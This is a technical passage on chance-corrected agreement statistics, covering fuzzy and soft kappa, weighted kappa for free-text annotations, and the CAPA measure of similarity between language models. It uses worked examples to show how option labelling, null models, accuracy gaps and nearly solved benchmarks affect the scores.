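The chance agreement calculation pairs rater 1's memberships on each item with rater 2's memberships on every item, combines each pair by the same rule, and averages the results. If the rule is multiplication, this average simplifies to the product of the two raters' average memberships, and the result is exactly soft Cohen. The average does not simplify this way if the rule is the minimum.

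Zuehlke, Geweniger and colleagues (2009), in *Fuzzy Fleiss-κ for Comparison of Fuzzy Classifiers*, compared the rules on artificial data. Two raters sort ten items into two categories, each using both categories equally often, and prefer the same category on eight items. The researchers then made both raters less decisive without changing any preference:

| Membership in the preferred category | Kappa with minimum | Kappa with product |
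|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.15 |

In the last row, the product gives 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625 for an item on which the raters prefer the same category, and 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.375 for one on which they differ. Observed agreement is 0.575 and chance agreement is 0.5, so kappa is 0.15. The minimum gives 0.75 + 0.25 = 1 and 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 for the same two kinds of item. Observed agreement is then 0.9 and chance agreement is 0.75, so kappa is 0.60.

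Zuehlke and colleagues recommend the minimum because they think raters who keep the same preferences should keep roughly the same score. That makes sense if 0.75 describes the item, such as a pixel on the border between two kinds of tissue. If 0.75 is the probability that a language model will give an answer, the low product score is also correct, because two such models would give different answers on many questions. The minimum measures how much the two distributions overlap, while the product measures how often two independent draws match.

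The choice also undermines the verbal scales that people use to interpret kappa. The same two raters get either 0.60 or 0.15, which are "moderate" and "slight" agreement on the scale that Zuehlke and colleagues reproduce.

Bhowmick, Basu and Mitra (2010), in *Determining Reliability of Subjective and Multi-label Emotion Annotation*, object to using the minimum for human raters. They asked five people how strongly news sentences evoked six emotions, and the ratings did not have to sum to 1. In one of their examples, a sentence gets 0.9 for fear and 0.6 for sadness. With such ratings the minimum ignores the higher value, so 0.3 and 0.4 combine to 0.3, and so do 0.3 and 0.9. The objection is weaker for answer distributions, because a model that gives one option more probability must give the others less, and the minimum reflects the difference there.

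Zuehlke and colleagues also extended the fuzzy kappa to several raters. Their version combines all the raters' memberships at once, while Fleiss counts agreeing pairs. If two of three models always give the same answer and the third always gives another, a third of the pairs agree, but the three-way agreement is 0. For a panel of judges, the three-way agreement therefore doesn't show that two members always agree.

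The paper's test on real data, in which three classifiers sorted pollen images into 13 types, is weak evidence for any rule. The classifiers' accuracies were 91.6%, 88.5% and 76.3%, so all three must have been right together on at least 56% of the images. The hard-label score should then be above 0.5, but the reported score is 0.30. The case for the minimum therefore depends on the artificial data.

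Kirilenko and Stepchenkova used the minimum for a different task, in which one item can belong to several categories. Two coders assigned each of 100 tourism photographs of Peru to up to four of 20 categories. For example, a photograph of a woman in traditional dress mending clothes belonged under "People", "Way of Life" and "Traditional Clothing". Fuzzy kappa was 0.81 (confidence interval 0.75–0.87) when all of a coder's choices counted equally and 0.80 when earlier choices counted more. Ordinary kappa on the first choices alone was 0.76 (0.67–0.85). The two intervals overlap heavily, so the study does not show that allowing multiple categories improved agreement.

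### Soft kappa for free text

*Consensus Measures for Unstructured Biomedical Text Annotations* (Wullschleger, Kreis and colleagues, 2026) uses "soft kappa" in a different sense, for raters who each write a description in their own words and express no uncertainty. The softness comes from the labels, since "fatigue" and "tiredness" may mean the same thing, partly the same thing or something different. A language model or another program estimates the probability that two descriptions are equivalent.

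Observed agreement is the average equivalence of the two raters' descriptions of the same item. Chance agreement is the average equivalence between a random description from one rater and a random description from the other, usually for different items. If two raters describe three items, and their descriptions of the same item have equivalences of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.10, observed agreement is 0.65. If each of the six pairs of descriptions of different items has an equivalence of 0.05, the average over all nine pairs is 0.25, and soft kappa is (0.65 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.53. Exact text matching would give a kappa of 0 if no two descriptions were identical.

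As Wullschleger and colleagues point out, this is a form of weighted kappa, which Cohen introduced in 1968 to give partial credit for near misses. Originally the researcher chose the weights, but here a model supplies them. Kirilenko and Stepchenkova use photographs of forests to show how weighted kappa differs from fuzzy kappa. Weighted kappa can treat "deciduous forest" against "coniferous forest" as a smaller disagreement than "deciduous forest" against "agricultural land", but each rater must pick one category. Fuzzy kappa lets a rater pick both kinds of forest.

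The results depend heavily on the program that estimates equivalence. Wullschleger and colleagues tested the method on 109 chest X-rays that radiologists had described in free text and also labelled from a fixed list. Cohen's kappa was 0.37 for the fixed labels. For the free text, exact matching gave 0.00, while equivalences taken from the written answers of the model Qwen3.5-9B gave 0.31. A method based on the token probabilities of MedGemma, a medical model, came within 0.005 of the true value on a set of skin images but was off by 0.26 on the X-rays. Methods that compare embeddings, which are numerical summaries of each text's meaning, tended to treat related conditions as the same.

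The two kinds of softness can go together. If w(k, l) is the equivalence of answers k and l, the agreement on one question becomes:

Σ over k and l of p1(k) · p2(l) · w(k, l)

The combined form reduces to soft Cohen when w is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise, and to the free-text version when each rater puts probability 1 on one description. It suits open-ended questions where a researcher samples many answers from each model and doesn't want to decide whether "umbrella" and "parasol" are the same answer.

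### What happens when the labels are arbitrary

All these coefficients assume that a category means the same thing on every item. Goel and colleagues object that this isn't true of the option letters in a multiple-choice test, because option A may be a date on one question and a chemical on the next, and the test's author could have put the options in any order.

Their two-question example, which has an expected agreement of 0.61, shows the consequences. Model 1 gives (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2), and model 2 gives (0.7, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.4). The average probabilities are (0.85, 0.15) for model 1 and (0.65, 0.35) for model 2, so:

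soft Cohen = (0.61 − 0.605) / (1 − 0.605) = 0.01

soft Scott = (0.61 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = −0.04

Both models choose A on both questions, so observed agreement and chance agreement are both 1 when computed from hard labels. Goel and colleagues report hard kappa and pi as 0.00, but the formula gives 0/0. *Pothen* correctly treats this case as undefined.

Now swap the option labels on the second question, so that the models give (0.2, 0.8) and (0.4, 0.6). Neither model has changed its mind about anything, and expected agreement is still 0.61. But both models' average probabilities are now (0.55, 0.45), which lowers chance agreement to 0.505 and raises soft Cohen to 0.105 / 0.495 = 0.21. The other coefficients change too:

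| Coefficient | Original labels | Labels of question 2 swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Hard kappa | undefined | 1 |
| Soft Cohen | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Soft Scott | −0.04 | 0.21 |
| Fuzzy kappa with minimum | 0.00 | 0.43 |

CAPA is 0.21 with either labelling, because it follows the correct option instead of the letter.

A longer test does not solve the problem. Two independent models that are each right on 90% of four-option questions, and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options, agree on 81.3% of the questions. If the correct answers are spread evenly over the four letters, each model uses each letter a quarter of the time. Chance agreement is then 0.25 and kappa is (0.813 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.75, so two independent models look very similar. If the test's author instead puts every correct answer under A, and the models still get the same questions right, chance agreement is 0.9² + 3 × 0.033²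 = 0.813 and kappa is 0.

Cohen's correction removes the agreement that arises when two models favour the same letter regardless of the question. But rotating the options also removes it, without making the score depend on the order of the options in the original test.

The same numbers make more sense when the categories are fixed. Suppose two judge models rate two texts as "unsafe" or "safe". We can't swap the labels on just one text, because "unsafe" means the same thing for both. Judge 1 gives "unsafe" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and judge 2 gives 0.7 and 0.6. A soft Cohen score of 0.01 is reasonable, since both judges lean towards "unsafe" on both texts and the data hardly show whether they react to the same features of a text.

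If we add two texts to which judge 1 gives "unsafe" probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1 and judge 2 gives 0.4 and 0.3, expected agreement stays at 0.61, but each judge's average probability of "unsafe" becomes 0.5. Chance agreement falls to 0.5, and soft Cohen's kappa rises to 0.22. This time the increase reflects a real similarity between the judges, because both now distinguish the same texts from one another.

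Goel and colleagues base part of their criticism of soft Cohen and soft Scott on a simulation with 10,000 two-option items, in which one model always strongly favoured the first option. Chance agreement stayed close to observed agreement even as the second model's probabilities approached the first's. This behaviour is a serious fault for multiple-choice questions, but it is often what a researcher wants for safety verdicts, because a judge that labels every text "safe" with 99% confidence provides no evidence that it can distinguish safe texts from unsafe ones.

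Kappa is still hard to interpret when a category is rare, even if the categories have fixed meanings. In an example that Artstein and Poesio discuss, both raters put 95% of items in one category, so they would agree on 90.5% of items by chance. An observed agreement of 90% then gives a kappa of about −0.05. Two safety judges who see mostly harmless texts could get this kappa while disagreeing on only one text in ten, so reports should give the raw agreement and category frequencies alongside kappa.

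## Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA)

Goel and colleagues designed CAPA for multiple-choice questions. It applies the usual chance correction to expected agreement, but estimates chance agreement from the probability each model gives to the correct options.

### The definition

The calculation has four steps:

1. Calculate the expected agreement, which is Σ p1(option) · p2(option) averaged over the questions.
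2. Calculate m1, the average probability that model 1 gives to the correct option, and m2, the same average for model 2.
3. Calculate chance agreement = m1·m2 + (1 − m1)(1 − m2) · average of 1 / (number of options − 1).
4. Calculate CAPA = (expected agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Step 3 gives the expected agreement of two imaginary models that treat every question alike. One assigns probability m1 to the correct option and divides the rest evenly among the distractors, and the other does the same with m2. On a four-option question, each distractor gets (1 − m1)/3 from one model and (1 − m2)/3 from the other. Multiplying these and summing over the three distractors gives (1 − m1)(1 − m2)/3.

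Leaving out the division would mean assuming that both models put all their wrong-answer probability on the same distractor. With m1 = m2 = 0.5 and four options, chance agreement would then be 0.50 instead of 0.33. The even split is also a simplification, since some distractors are more plausible than others.

When questions on a test have different numbers of options, step 3 must average the fractions for the individual questions. If half the questions have two options and half have ten, the fractions are 1 and 1/9, and their average is 0.56. Using the average number of options, six, would give 1/5 = 0.20 and underestimate chance agreement.

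CAPA follows Cohen rather than Scott in keeping a separate average for each model. Goel and colleagues defend this choice with two pairs of models, each with an observed agreement of 0.5 on two-option questions. One pair has accuracies of 20% and 80%, and the other has 50% and 50%. Scott's method would average the accuracies within each pair, so both pairs would have a chance agreement of 0.5 and a score of 0. With separate accuracies, chance agreement for the unequal pair is only 0.32 and its score is 0.26. The unequal pair is therefore more similar relative to chance, although Goel and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from these numbers.

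The averages m1 and m2 replace the accuracies used in error consistency, but they can differ from them. A perfectly calibrated model's average approaches its accuracy only if the model also puts nearly all its probability on one option, a condition Goel and colleagues leave out. For example, a model that gives (0.7, 0.3) on every two-option question and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its average probability on the correct option is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58.

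### The two-question example

In the example with an expected agreement of 0.61, the first option is correct on question 1 and the second option is correct on question 2:

| | Correct option | Model 1 | Model 2 | Expected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | first | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.7, 0.3) | 0.66 |
| Question 2 | second | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.56 |

Model 1's average probability on the correct option is (0.9 + 0.2)/2 = 0.55, and model 2's is (0.7 + 0.4)/2 = 0.55. (Both models have an accuracy of 50%, so the average can exceed accuracy, contrary to what the paper's appendix states.) With two options, the fraction in step 3 is 1, so:

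chance agreement = 0.55 × 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.505

CAPA = (0.61 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) = 0.105 / 0.495 = 0.21

CAPA is much lower than the error consistency of 1 because the models are not very confident, so answers drawn from their distributions would often differ.

### What the score measures with two options

On a two-option test, CAPA has a simpler form. Let a and b be the probabilities that the two models give to the correct option of a question. Their expected agreement on that question is:

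ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) = 1 − a − b + 2ab

Averaging over the questions gives 1 − m1 − m2 + 2 · average(ab), while chance agreement is 1 − m1 − m2 + 2·m1·m2. The difference is twice the covariance of a and b, which is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Therefore:

CAPA = 2 · Cov(a, b) / [m1(1 − m2) + m2(1 − m1)]

In the example, the values of a are 0.9 and 0.2, which are 0.35 above and below their average of 0.55. The values of b are 0.7 and 0.4, which are 0.15 above and below the same average. The covariance is 0.35 × 0.15 = 0.0525, and the numerator is twice that, 0.105. The denominator is 0.55 × 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.495, so the score is again 0.21.

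A positive score means the two models tend to give the correct option more probability on the same questions. A negative score means one model tends to do better where the other does worse. A score of 0 means the two probabilities have no linear relationship across questions.

A CAPA of 0 is not enough to conclude that two models use independent strategies, because two identical models can score 0 if their probabilities never change from question to question. Geirhos and colleagues do interpret a value of 0 that way for error consistency. A positive CAPA can arise just because some questions are harder than others, since most models will give the correct option less probability on harder questions, even if they have nothing else in common.

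The covariance formula also links CAPA to soft Cohen's kappa. If we relabel a two-option test so that the correct option always comes first, the two models' average probabilities for the first label are m1 and m2. Cohen's chance agreement is then m1·m2 + (1 − m1)(1 − m2), as in CAPA, so the two scores are equal. This is why swapping the labels of question 2 in the example raises soft Cohen from 0.01 to 0.21. With more options, the two scores are about equal on a long test if we also put the distractors in random order, because each distractor label then gets about the same average probability.

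### What more options add

If every question has K options, the difference between expected and chance agreement has two parts:

K/(K − 1) · Cov(a, b) + average of Σ d1(distractor) · d2(distractor)

Here d1 is the probability model 1 gives a distractor minus the average probability it gives the distractors on that question, and d2 is the same for model 2. The covariance measures whether the models do well on the same questions, and the sum measures whether they favour the same distractors.

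For example, suppose two models take a test of two questions with four options each. On question 1, both models give the correct option a probability of 0.7 and each distractor 0.1. On question 2, each model gives 0.7 to one distractor and 0.1 to every other option, including the correct one. Each model's average probability on the correct option is 0.4, so chance agreement is 0.16 + 0.36/3 = 0.28. The covariance part is 4/3 × 0.09 = 0.12, regardless of which distractor each model gives 0.7.

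If both models favour the same distractor, the other part is also 0.12, and CAPA is 0.24/0.72 = 0.33. If they favour different distractors, that part is −0.06, and CAPA is 0.06/0.72 = 0.08. Error consistency is 1 in both cases. (The two models in the first case are exact copies, and they score well below 1 because two draws from the same distribution often differ.)

### Discrete CAPA

When probabilities are unavailable, a researcher can assign probability 1 to each model's top answer and 0 to the others. Expected agreement then becomes raw agreement, m1 and m2 become the two models' accuracies, and with two options CAPA equals error consistency.

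Klein and colleagues' copying interpretation of error consistency also applies to discrete CAPA. If two models are equally accurate, and the copying model spreads its errors evenly over the distractors in the answers it doesn't copy, the score equals the fraction of answers it copies, apart from sampling noise.

The earlier models A and B, with accuracies of 80% and 70%, show how discrete CAPA treats shared errors. On a 100-question test they were both right on 62 questions and both wrong on 12, which gave an error consistency of 0.32. If the test has four options, chance agreement is 0.56 + 0.06/3 = 0.58. The score then depends on how many of the 12 shared failures have the same wrong answer:

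| Same wrong answers | Raw agreement | Discrete CAPA | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 12 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 7 of 12 | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| 12 of 12 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.32 |

In the last row, discrete CAPA is higher than error consistency because two independent models would rarely choose the same one of three distractors.

CAPA counts the 62 shared right answers as agreement and relies on the chance correction to remove their effect. Tieman and Markou exclude them because they want to know whether one model exposes the other's errors. In the middle row, A and B give the same wrong answer on 7 of the 38 questions that at least one of them gets wrong, or 18% before any chance correction. This share is the fraction of the 38 questions that both get wrong (12/38) multiplied by the fraction of those 12 on which they choose the same wrong answer (7/12).

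### More than two models

For a group of models, Goel and colleagues average the expected agreement and the chance agreement separately over all pairs, then put the two averages into the usual formula.

Suppose a third model joins the two-question example and gives the correct option 0.6 on question 1 and 0.7 on question 2. The three pairs are:

| Pair | Expected agreement | Chance agreement | CAPA |
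|---|---|---|---|
| Models 1 and 2 | 0.61 | 0.505 | 0.21 |
| Models 1 and 3 | 0.48 | 0.515 | −0.07 |
| Models 2 and 3 | 0.50 | 0.515 | −0.03 |

The averages are 0.530 and 0.512, so the group's CAPA is 0.018/0.488 = 0.04. This low score doesn't show that two of the three models are fairly similar, so anyone choosing a panel of judges also needs the pairwise scores.

The group score is an average of the pairwise scores, with each pair weighted by 1 minus its chance agreement, so accurate pairs count for less. On a two-option test, a pair with m1 = m2 = 0.95 has a weight of 0.095, while a pair with m1 = m2 = 0.6 has a weight of 0.48. Two strong models that make the same errors would hardly affect the score of a group of mostly weak models.

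### Fixed classes and exact-match answers

If every item has the same possible labels, such as "safe", "unsafe" and "unclear", the same formula works with the number of classes in place of the number of options. Goel and colleagues also suggest a version that accounts for models that favour certain wrong classes. It averages the probability that each model wrongly gives to each class, multiplies the two models' averages for each class, and adds up the products.

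The suggested formula needs correcting before use because its averages include items on which a class is correct and contributes nothing. For example, if each of three classes is correct on a third of the items, and both models always give 0.8 to the correct class and 0.1 to each wrong one, the standard formula gives 0.2 × 0.2 / 2 = 0.02 for chance agreement on wrong classes, which is correct for these models. The suggested formula gives each class an average of 0.067, so the total is only 3 × 0.067² ≈ 0.013.

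Some tests ask for a free answer, such as a number, and compare it with a reference answer. For these, Goel and colleagues recommend a discrete version that treats the chance of two independent models giving the same wrong answer as zero:

chance agreement = acc1 · acc2

Observed agreement is the share of questions on which the two models give the same answer. If models A and B gave the same wrong answer on 7 questions of such a test, their score would be (0.69 − 0.56) / 0.44 = 0.30.

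This version suits questions with many plausible wrong answers. It would exaggerate the similarity of two models on questions whose answer is almost always 0, 1 or 2, because independent models would often give the same wrong number. Differences in format make models look less similar than they are. If one model writes "0.5" and the other writes "1/2", a lenient grader marks both as right, but a text comparison counts them as a disagreement. Tieman and Markou avoid most of this problem by converting numeric answers to a standard form before comparing them.

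### Where the answer key comes in

The correct answers are needed only to calculate m1 and m2, or the two accuracies in the discrete versions. The Python package *lm sim*, available on PyPI, calculates CAPA from the two models' probabilities and the position of the correct option for each question. It also calculates discrete CAPA and error consistency.

The formula for chance agreement uses the answer key only to calculate two averages, m1 and m2. A researcher with a large unlabelled test could therefore label a random sample of its questions, estimate m1 and m2 from that sample, and calculate chance agreement for the whole test. The estimates need to be accurate, because any error in them changes the result.

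### Confident models that never vary

Suppose two models both assign probability 0.99 to the correct option on every question of a two-option test. Their expected agreement is 0.9801 + 0.0001 = 0.9802, and chance agreement is also 0.9802, so CAPA is 0. It would still be 0 if both models always assigned 0.6, or both always assigned 0.9999. If both always assigned exactly 1, the formula would divide zero by zero.

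This conflicts with Goel and colleagues' claim that CAPA approaches 1 as both models' probabilities for the correct option approach 1. They prove that expected agreement approaches 1, but chance agreement does too, and CAPA depends on how the two compare.

On a two-option test, the score in fact approaches 0 if the models become confident in the correct answer on every question. Suppose neither model ever gives the wrong option more than ε, and let e1 and e2 be the average probabilities they give it. The average product of the two wrong probabilities is at most ε times the smaller of e1 and e2, and so at most ε(e1 + e2)/2. Therefore:

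CAPA ≤ [ε(e1 + e2) − 2·e1·e2] / [e1 + e2 − 2·e1·e2] ≤ ε

Two models that always give the correct option at least 0.99 cannot score above 0.01.

A high score requires the models to be confidently wrong together on some questions. In the two-option simulation by Goel and colleagues, model 1 always gives the first option a probability of 0.99 and is right on 90% of the questions. If model 2 does the same, the formula gives a CAPA of 0.90. This score depends on both models being right on 90% of the questions and wrong on the other 10%; if the first option were always correct, they would score 0.

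If model 2 instead gives the first option 0.65, its top-1 answers still match model 1's and error consistency is still 1, but CAPA is only 0.13. Part of the drop comes from a limit on the score. Model 1 gives the correct option an average probability of 0.892 and model 2 gives it 0.62, so their expected agreement cannot exceed 1 − (0.892 − 0.62) = 0.728, and CAPA cannot exceed 0.33. A difference in accuracy limits error consistency in the same way, but CAPA is also limited when equally accurate models differ in confidence.

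### Nearly solved benchmarks

When both models are almost always right, 1 minus chance agreement is tiny, and a few questions determine the score. Take two models that each make five errors on a 500-question test with four options. Chance agreement is 0.9801 + 0.0001/3 = 0.98013, which leaves a denominator of 0.01987. Discrete CAPA depends on how many errors they share, with the same wrong answer:

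| Shared errors | Raw agreement | Discrete CAPA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.980 | −0.01 |
| 1 | 0.984 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.988 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 1.000 | 1.00 |

Each shared error adds about 0.20. If the models were right on only half of the questions, turning two separate errors into one shared error would add 0.006.

Klein and colleagues studied this problem for error consistency and note that the same considerations apply to CAPA. They recommend using at least 1,000 questions, with accuracy around 75% and no higher than 90%. They also recommend reporting a bootstrap interval, calculated by resampling the questions.

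The bootstrap does not fully solve the problem when a model's accuracy is close to perfect. If a model makes only two errors on 500 questions, about 14% of the random draws will contain neither. The model is perfect in those draws, so its discrete CAPA with any imperfect model is 0. Such draws pull the resampled scores below the true value, as Klein and colleagues found for error consistency.

Errors in the answer key can distort CAPA more than sampling noise, because adding questions does not remove them. Suppose two independent models each give the truly correct answer on 98% of four-option questions and spread their errors evenly. Their raw agreement is 0.9605, and with a perfect key their discrete CAPA is 0. If the key is wrong on a random 2% of questions, both models will usually give the truly correct answer on those questions and be marked as sharing an error. Their measured accuracies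 fall to 96.05%, chance agreement falls to 0.923, and CAPA rises to 0.037/0.077 = 0.49. On a nearly solved test, researchers should therefore check the questions marked wrong for both models before concluding that the models are similar.

Goel and colleagues used two benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, partly because leading models were not yet close to perfect scores on them. A measure that uses only errors also needs enough of them. Tieman and Markou measured how often five models that all fail on a question give the same wrong answer, and required at least 30 usable questions for each group of five. They left out the mathematics benchmark GSM8K because too few groups met this requirement.

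### Negative scores

CAPA can equal −1 only if expected agreement is 0 and chance agreement is exactly 0.5. On a two-option test, this happens when the two models always put probability 1 on different options and each is right on half of the questions. CAPA cannot fall below −0.5 with four options, or below about −0.38 with ten.

The lower limit is much closer to 0 for accurate models, because they must agree on many questions. Two models that are each right on 90% of a two-option test agree on at least 80% of it, even if they never get the same question wrong. Their chance agreement is 0.82, so the lowest possible discrete score is −0.02/0.18 = −0.11. The bounds that Geirhos and colleagues derived for error consistency give the same figure.

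Goel and colleagues illustrate the problem by changing their simulation so that model 2 always gives the second option 0.99. The models now contradict each other on every item, but their accuracies are 90% and 10%, and the formula gives a CAPA of only −0.21. The paper considers this unimportant for ordinary benchmarks, since developers train models to be accurate and there will always be some agreement. For uses such as preference judgments, it suggests a different denominator whenever expected agreement is below chance:

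rescaled CAPA = (expected agreement − chance agreement) / (chance agreement − minimum agreement)

minimum agreement = max(0, m1 + m2 − 1)

In the simulation, the minimum is 0 and the score becomes −0.90. For the two models with 90% accuracy that never fail together, the minimum is 0.80 and the score becomes −1. Preference judgments often have no correct answer, so a researcher would have to choose a reference, such as the option most human raters preferred, before calculating m1 and m2.

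The idea comes from Safak (2020). *Min-Mid-Max Scaling, Limits of Agreement, and Agreement Score* derives the lowest agreement that two raters can have given how often each uses each category. Safak's minimum depends on the category with the largest product of the two raters' frequencies, while the CAPA paper's version always uses the correct option. The difference matters on two-option tests when both models are usually wrong. If each is right on 30% of the questions, they must both be wrong on at least 40%, so the true minimum is 0.40, but the CAPA paper's formula gives 0. If the models agree on exactly 40%, ordinary CAPA is −0.43, the CAPA paper's rescaled score is −0.31, and the score with Safak's minimum is −1. With three or more options, the CAPA paper's minimum is correct because two models can choose different wrong options.

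Rescaling also makes scores much noisier on nearly solved tests. If two models each make five errors on 500 two-option questions and share none of them, their agreement is 0.98, the minimum possible at that accuracy, and their rescaled score is −1. One shared error would raise the score to 0.19. Independent models with five errors each would share none about 95% of the time, so they would usually get the rescaled score for complete opposites, while their ordinary CAPA would be −0.01.

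## Which chance agreement should be subtracted

The correction formula subtracts the agreement that two independent models would reach, but "independent" can mean several things. Two otherwise unrelated models may still be equally accurate, do badly on the same questions or choose the same plausible wrong answers. A researcher has to decide which of these count as similarity. That decision determines the null model, which is the statistical term for a description of how independent models would behave. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that excess agreement exists only relative to the chosen null model.

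They also prove that a flexible enough null model can explain any pattern of right and wrong answers. In the extreme case, the null model gives each model a separate probability of success on each question, equal to 1 where the model was right and 0 where it was wrong. The null model then accounts for all agreement, leaving no similarity to measure. A useful null model must be less flexible than this, and how flexible it should be depends on the purpose of the score.

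### Separate or pooled accuracies

CAPA follows Cohen's kappa in keeping the two models' accuracies separate. Averaging them, as in Scott's pi, would raise chance agreement on a two-option test by half the square of the accuracy gap. For models with accuracies of 80% and 70%, chance agreement would rise from 0.62 to 0.625, and the score would hardly change.

The choice matters when the two models' accuracies differ widely. Two independent models with accuracies of 90% and 50% agree on half of the questions. Using their separate accuracies gives a chance agreement of 0.50 and a score of 0. Using the pooled accuracy of 70% gives a chance agreement of 0.58 and a score of −0.19, so pooling counts the difference in accuracy as disagreement. That makes sense for raters who are supposed to be interchangeable. Goel and colleagues cite Thakur and colleagues (2024), who recommend Scott's pi for comparing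 judge models with human annotators. Pooling makes less sense for a similarity score meant to add information beyond the two accuracies.

Goel and colleagues defend separate accuracies with an impossible example. In it, two models with accuracies of 20% and 80% agree on half of the questions in a two-option test. The better model gets 60 more questions right per 100, so the two models must differ on at least 60% of the questions and can agree on at most 40%. At 40% agreement, the score with separate accuracies is (0.40 − 0.32) / 0.68 = 0.12, not the 0.26 in the example.

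Correcting the example strengthens the argument. With pooled accuracies, the score at the same maximum agreement is (0.40 − 0.50) / 0.50 = −0.20. The two models agree as often as their accuracies allow, yet the score makes them look less similar than they would be by chance.

### The ceiling for models of unequal accuracy

The same reasoning gives a general limit, which Geirhos and colleagues derived for error consistency:

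agreement ≤ 1 − |acc1 − acc2|

The limit holds for any number of options, because two models always give different answers when exactly one of them is right. On a two-option test, it caps the corrected score at:

2 · low · (1 − high) / [high · (1 − low) + low · (1 − high)]

Here "high" and "low" are the two accuracies. The cap depends on where the accuracies lie as well as on the gap between them:

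| Accuracies | Highest agreement | Highest score, two options | Highest discrete CAPA, four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| 90% and 70% | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| 99% and 79% | 0.80 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) shows that when two models' accuracies differ by d, the two-option cap is at most (1 − d)² / (1 + d²). The cap equals this value when one accuracy is as far above 50% as the other is below it, as in the first row.

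These caps can mislead anyone who compares scores across pairs. Klein and colleagues point out that two people usually differ less in accuracy than a person and a neural network do, so pairs of people can reach a higher error consistency. Tieman and Markou found a similar problem with groups of five models. When they compared groups with the same average accuracy, part of the apparent effect of diversity came from the spread of accuracies within each group, so they also matched the groups on the accuracy gap.

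The gap in accuracy also makes it harder to interpret error consistency as the fraction of results that one model copies from another. Klein and colleagues show that when accuracies differ, the score is the copied fraction multiplied by a factor that depends on which model does the copying. For accuracies of 90% and 70%, the maximum score of 0.41 could mean that the weaker model copies 78% of the stronger one's results, or that the stronger model copies 33% of the weaker one's. The factor is 1 if the copied model is right on exactly half of the questions, so Klein and colleagues recommend choosing such a set of questions when comparing several models with one reference.

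### What the even-spread assumption means

For wrong answers, CAPA's null model divides each model's remaining probability evenly among the distractors. This looks like a claim that models have no favourite mistakes, but it is much weaker. Take a question on which both models strongly favour distractor B:

| | A (correct) | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
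| Model 2 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The products for the three distractors add up to 0.30 + 0.004 + 0.001 = 0.305. If we relabel model 2's distractors at random, the 0.60 it gives to one of them is equally likely to fall on B, C or D. Each of model 1's distractor probabilities is then multiplied by each of model 2's one time in three, so the sum averages one third of the product of the two models' total distractor probabilities, or (0.60 × 0.70) / 3 = 0.14. The even-spread assumption gives the same number, 3 × 0.20 × 0.233 = 0.14.

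CAPA's null model therefore allows each model to strongly favour some answers, as long as one model's favourites are unrelated to the other's. The difference between 0.305 and 0.14 shows they are related on this question, but not why. The models may have learned the same mistake from the same text, or B may be the mistake anyone would make.

Relabelling the distractors leaves each model's probability on the correct option unchanged on every question, so it reproduces only part of CAPA's null model. To reproduce all of it, a researcher would pair model 1's distribution on one question with model 2's distribution on a randomly chosen question, line up the correct options and shuffle the distractors. If all questions have the same number of options, the average agreement over such pairings is exactly CAPA's chance agreement.

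### Separating difficulty from shared distractors

These two kinds of shuffling correspond to the two parts of CAPA's numerator. On a question with K options, where the models give the correct option probabilities a and b, expected agreement is:

a·b + (1 − a)(1 − b)/(K − 1) + Σ d1·d2

As before, d1 and d2 are the differences between each distractor's probability and the model's average distractor probability on that question. For the question above, this is 0.12 + 0.14 + 0.165 = 0.425.

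Averaged over the test, a·b exceeds m1·m2 by Cov(a, b), and (1 − a)(1 − b) exceeds (1 − m1)(1 − m2) by the same amount. Subtracting CAPA's chance agreement therefore leaves the two parts given earlier, K/(K − 1) · Cov(a, b) for shared difficulty and the average of Σ d1·d2 for shared distractors.

Two models can get a substantial score just because they find the same questions hard. Suppose half of a four-option test is easy and half is hard, and each model is right on 90% of the easy questions and 30% of the hard ones. Their errors are otherwise independent, and they choose distractors at random. They agree on 53.3% of the questions, while CAPA's chance agreement is 41.3%, so discrete CAPA is 0.12 / 0.587 = 0.20. If chance agreement accounted for difficulty, it would also be 53.3%, and the score would be 0.

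Relabelling the distractors without shuffling the questions provides such a null model, because subtracting the resulting agreement removes the covariance part of the score and leaves only the part due to shared distractors. In the earlier example of two models that do well on one question and badly on the other, CAPA was 0.33 when their most likely distractors matched and 0.08 when they differed. With relabelling as the baseline, the scores are 0.20 and −0.10. The negative score is easier to interpret than 0.08, since the models' most likely mistakes differ in that case.

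Jo and colleagues tested the effect of difficulty on real data. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates an ability for each test-taker and a difficulty for each question. In its simplest form, it sets:

P(model j succeeds on item i) = Φ(a_i · ability_j + d_i)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, a_i describes how strongly success depends on ability, and d_i is higher for easier items. The researchers fitted this to 72 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard and 451 on Hugging Face's, then measured the correlation between two models' residuals, the differences between actual and predicted results. Without d_i, the correlations were slightly higher than with the null models of Goel and colleagues or Kim and colleagues. Including d_i reduced the correlations substantially, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

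Jo and colleagues say they remove the effect of question difficulty, but their method removes more than that. It treats every option as a separate item and counts a model as correct on a distractor when the model doesn't choose it. A distractor that many models choose therefore counts as a difficult item. The null model accounts for both parts of CAPA's numerator, to the extent that other models have difficulty with the same questions and favour the same distractors.

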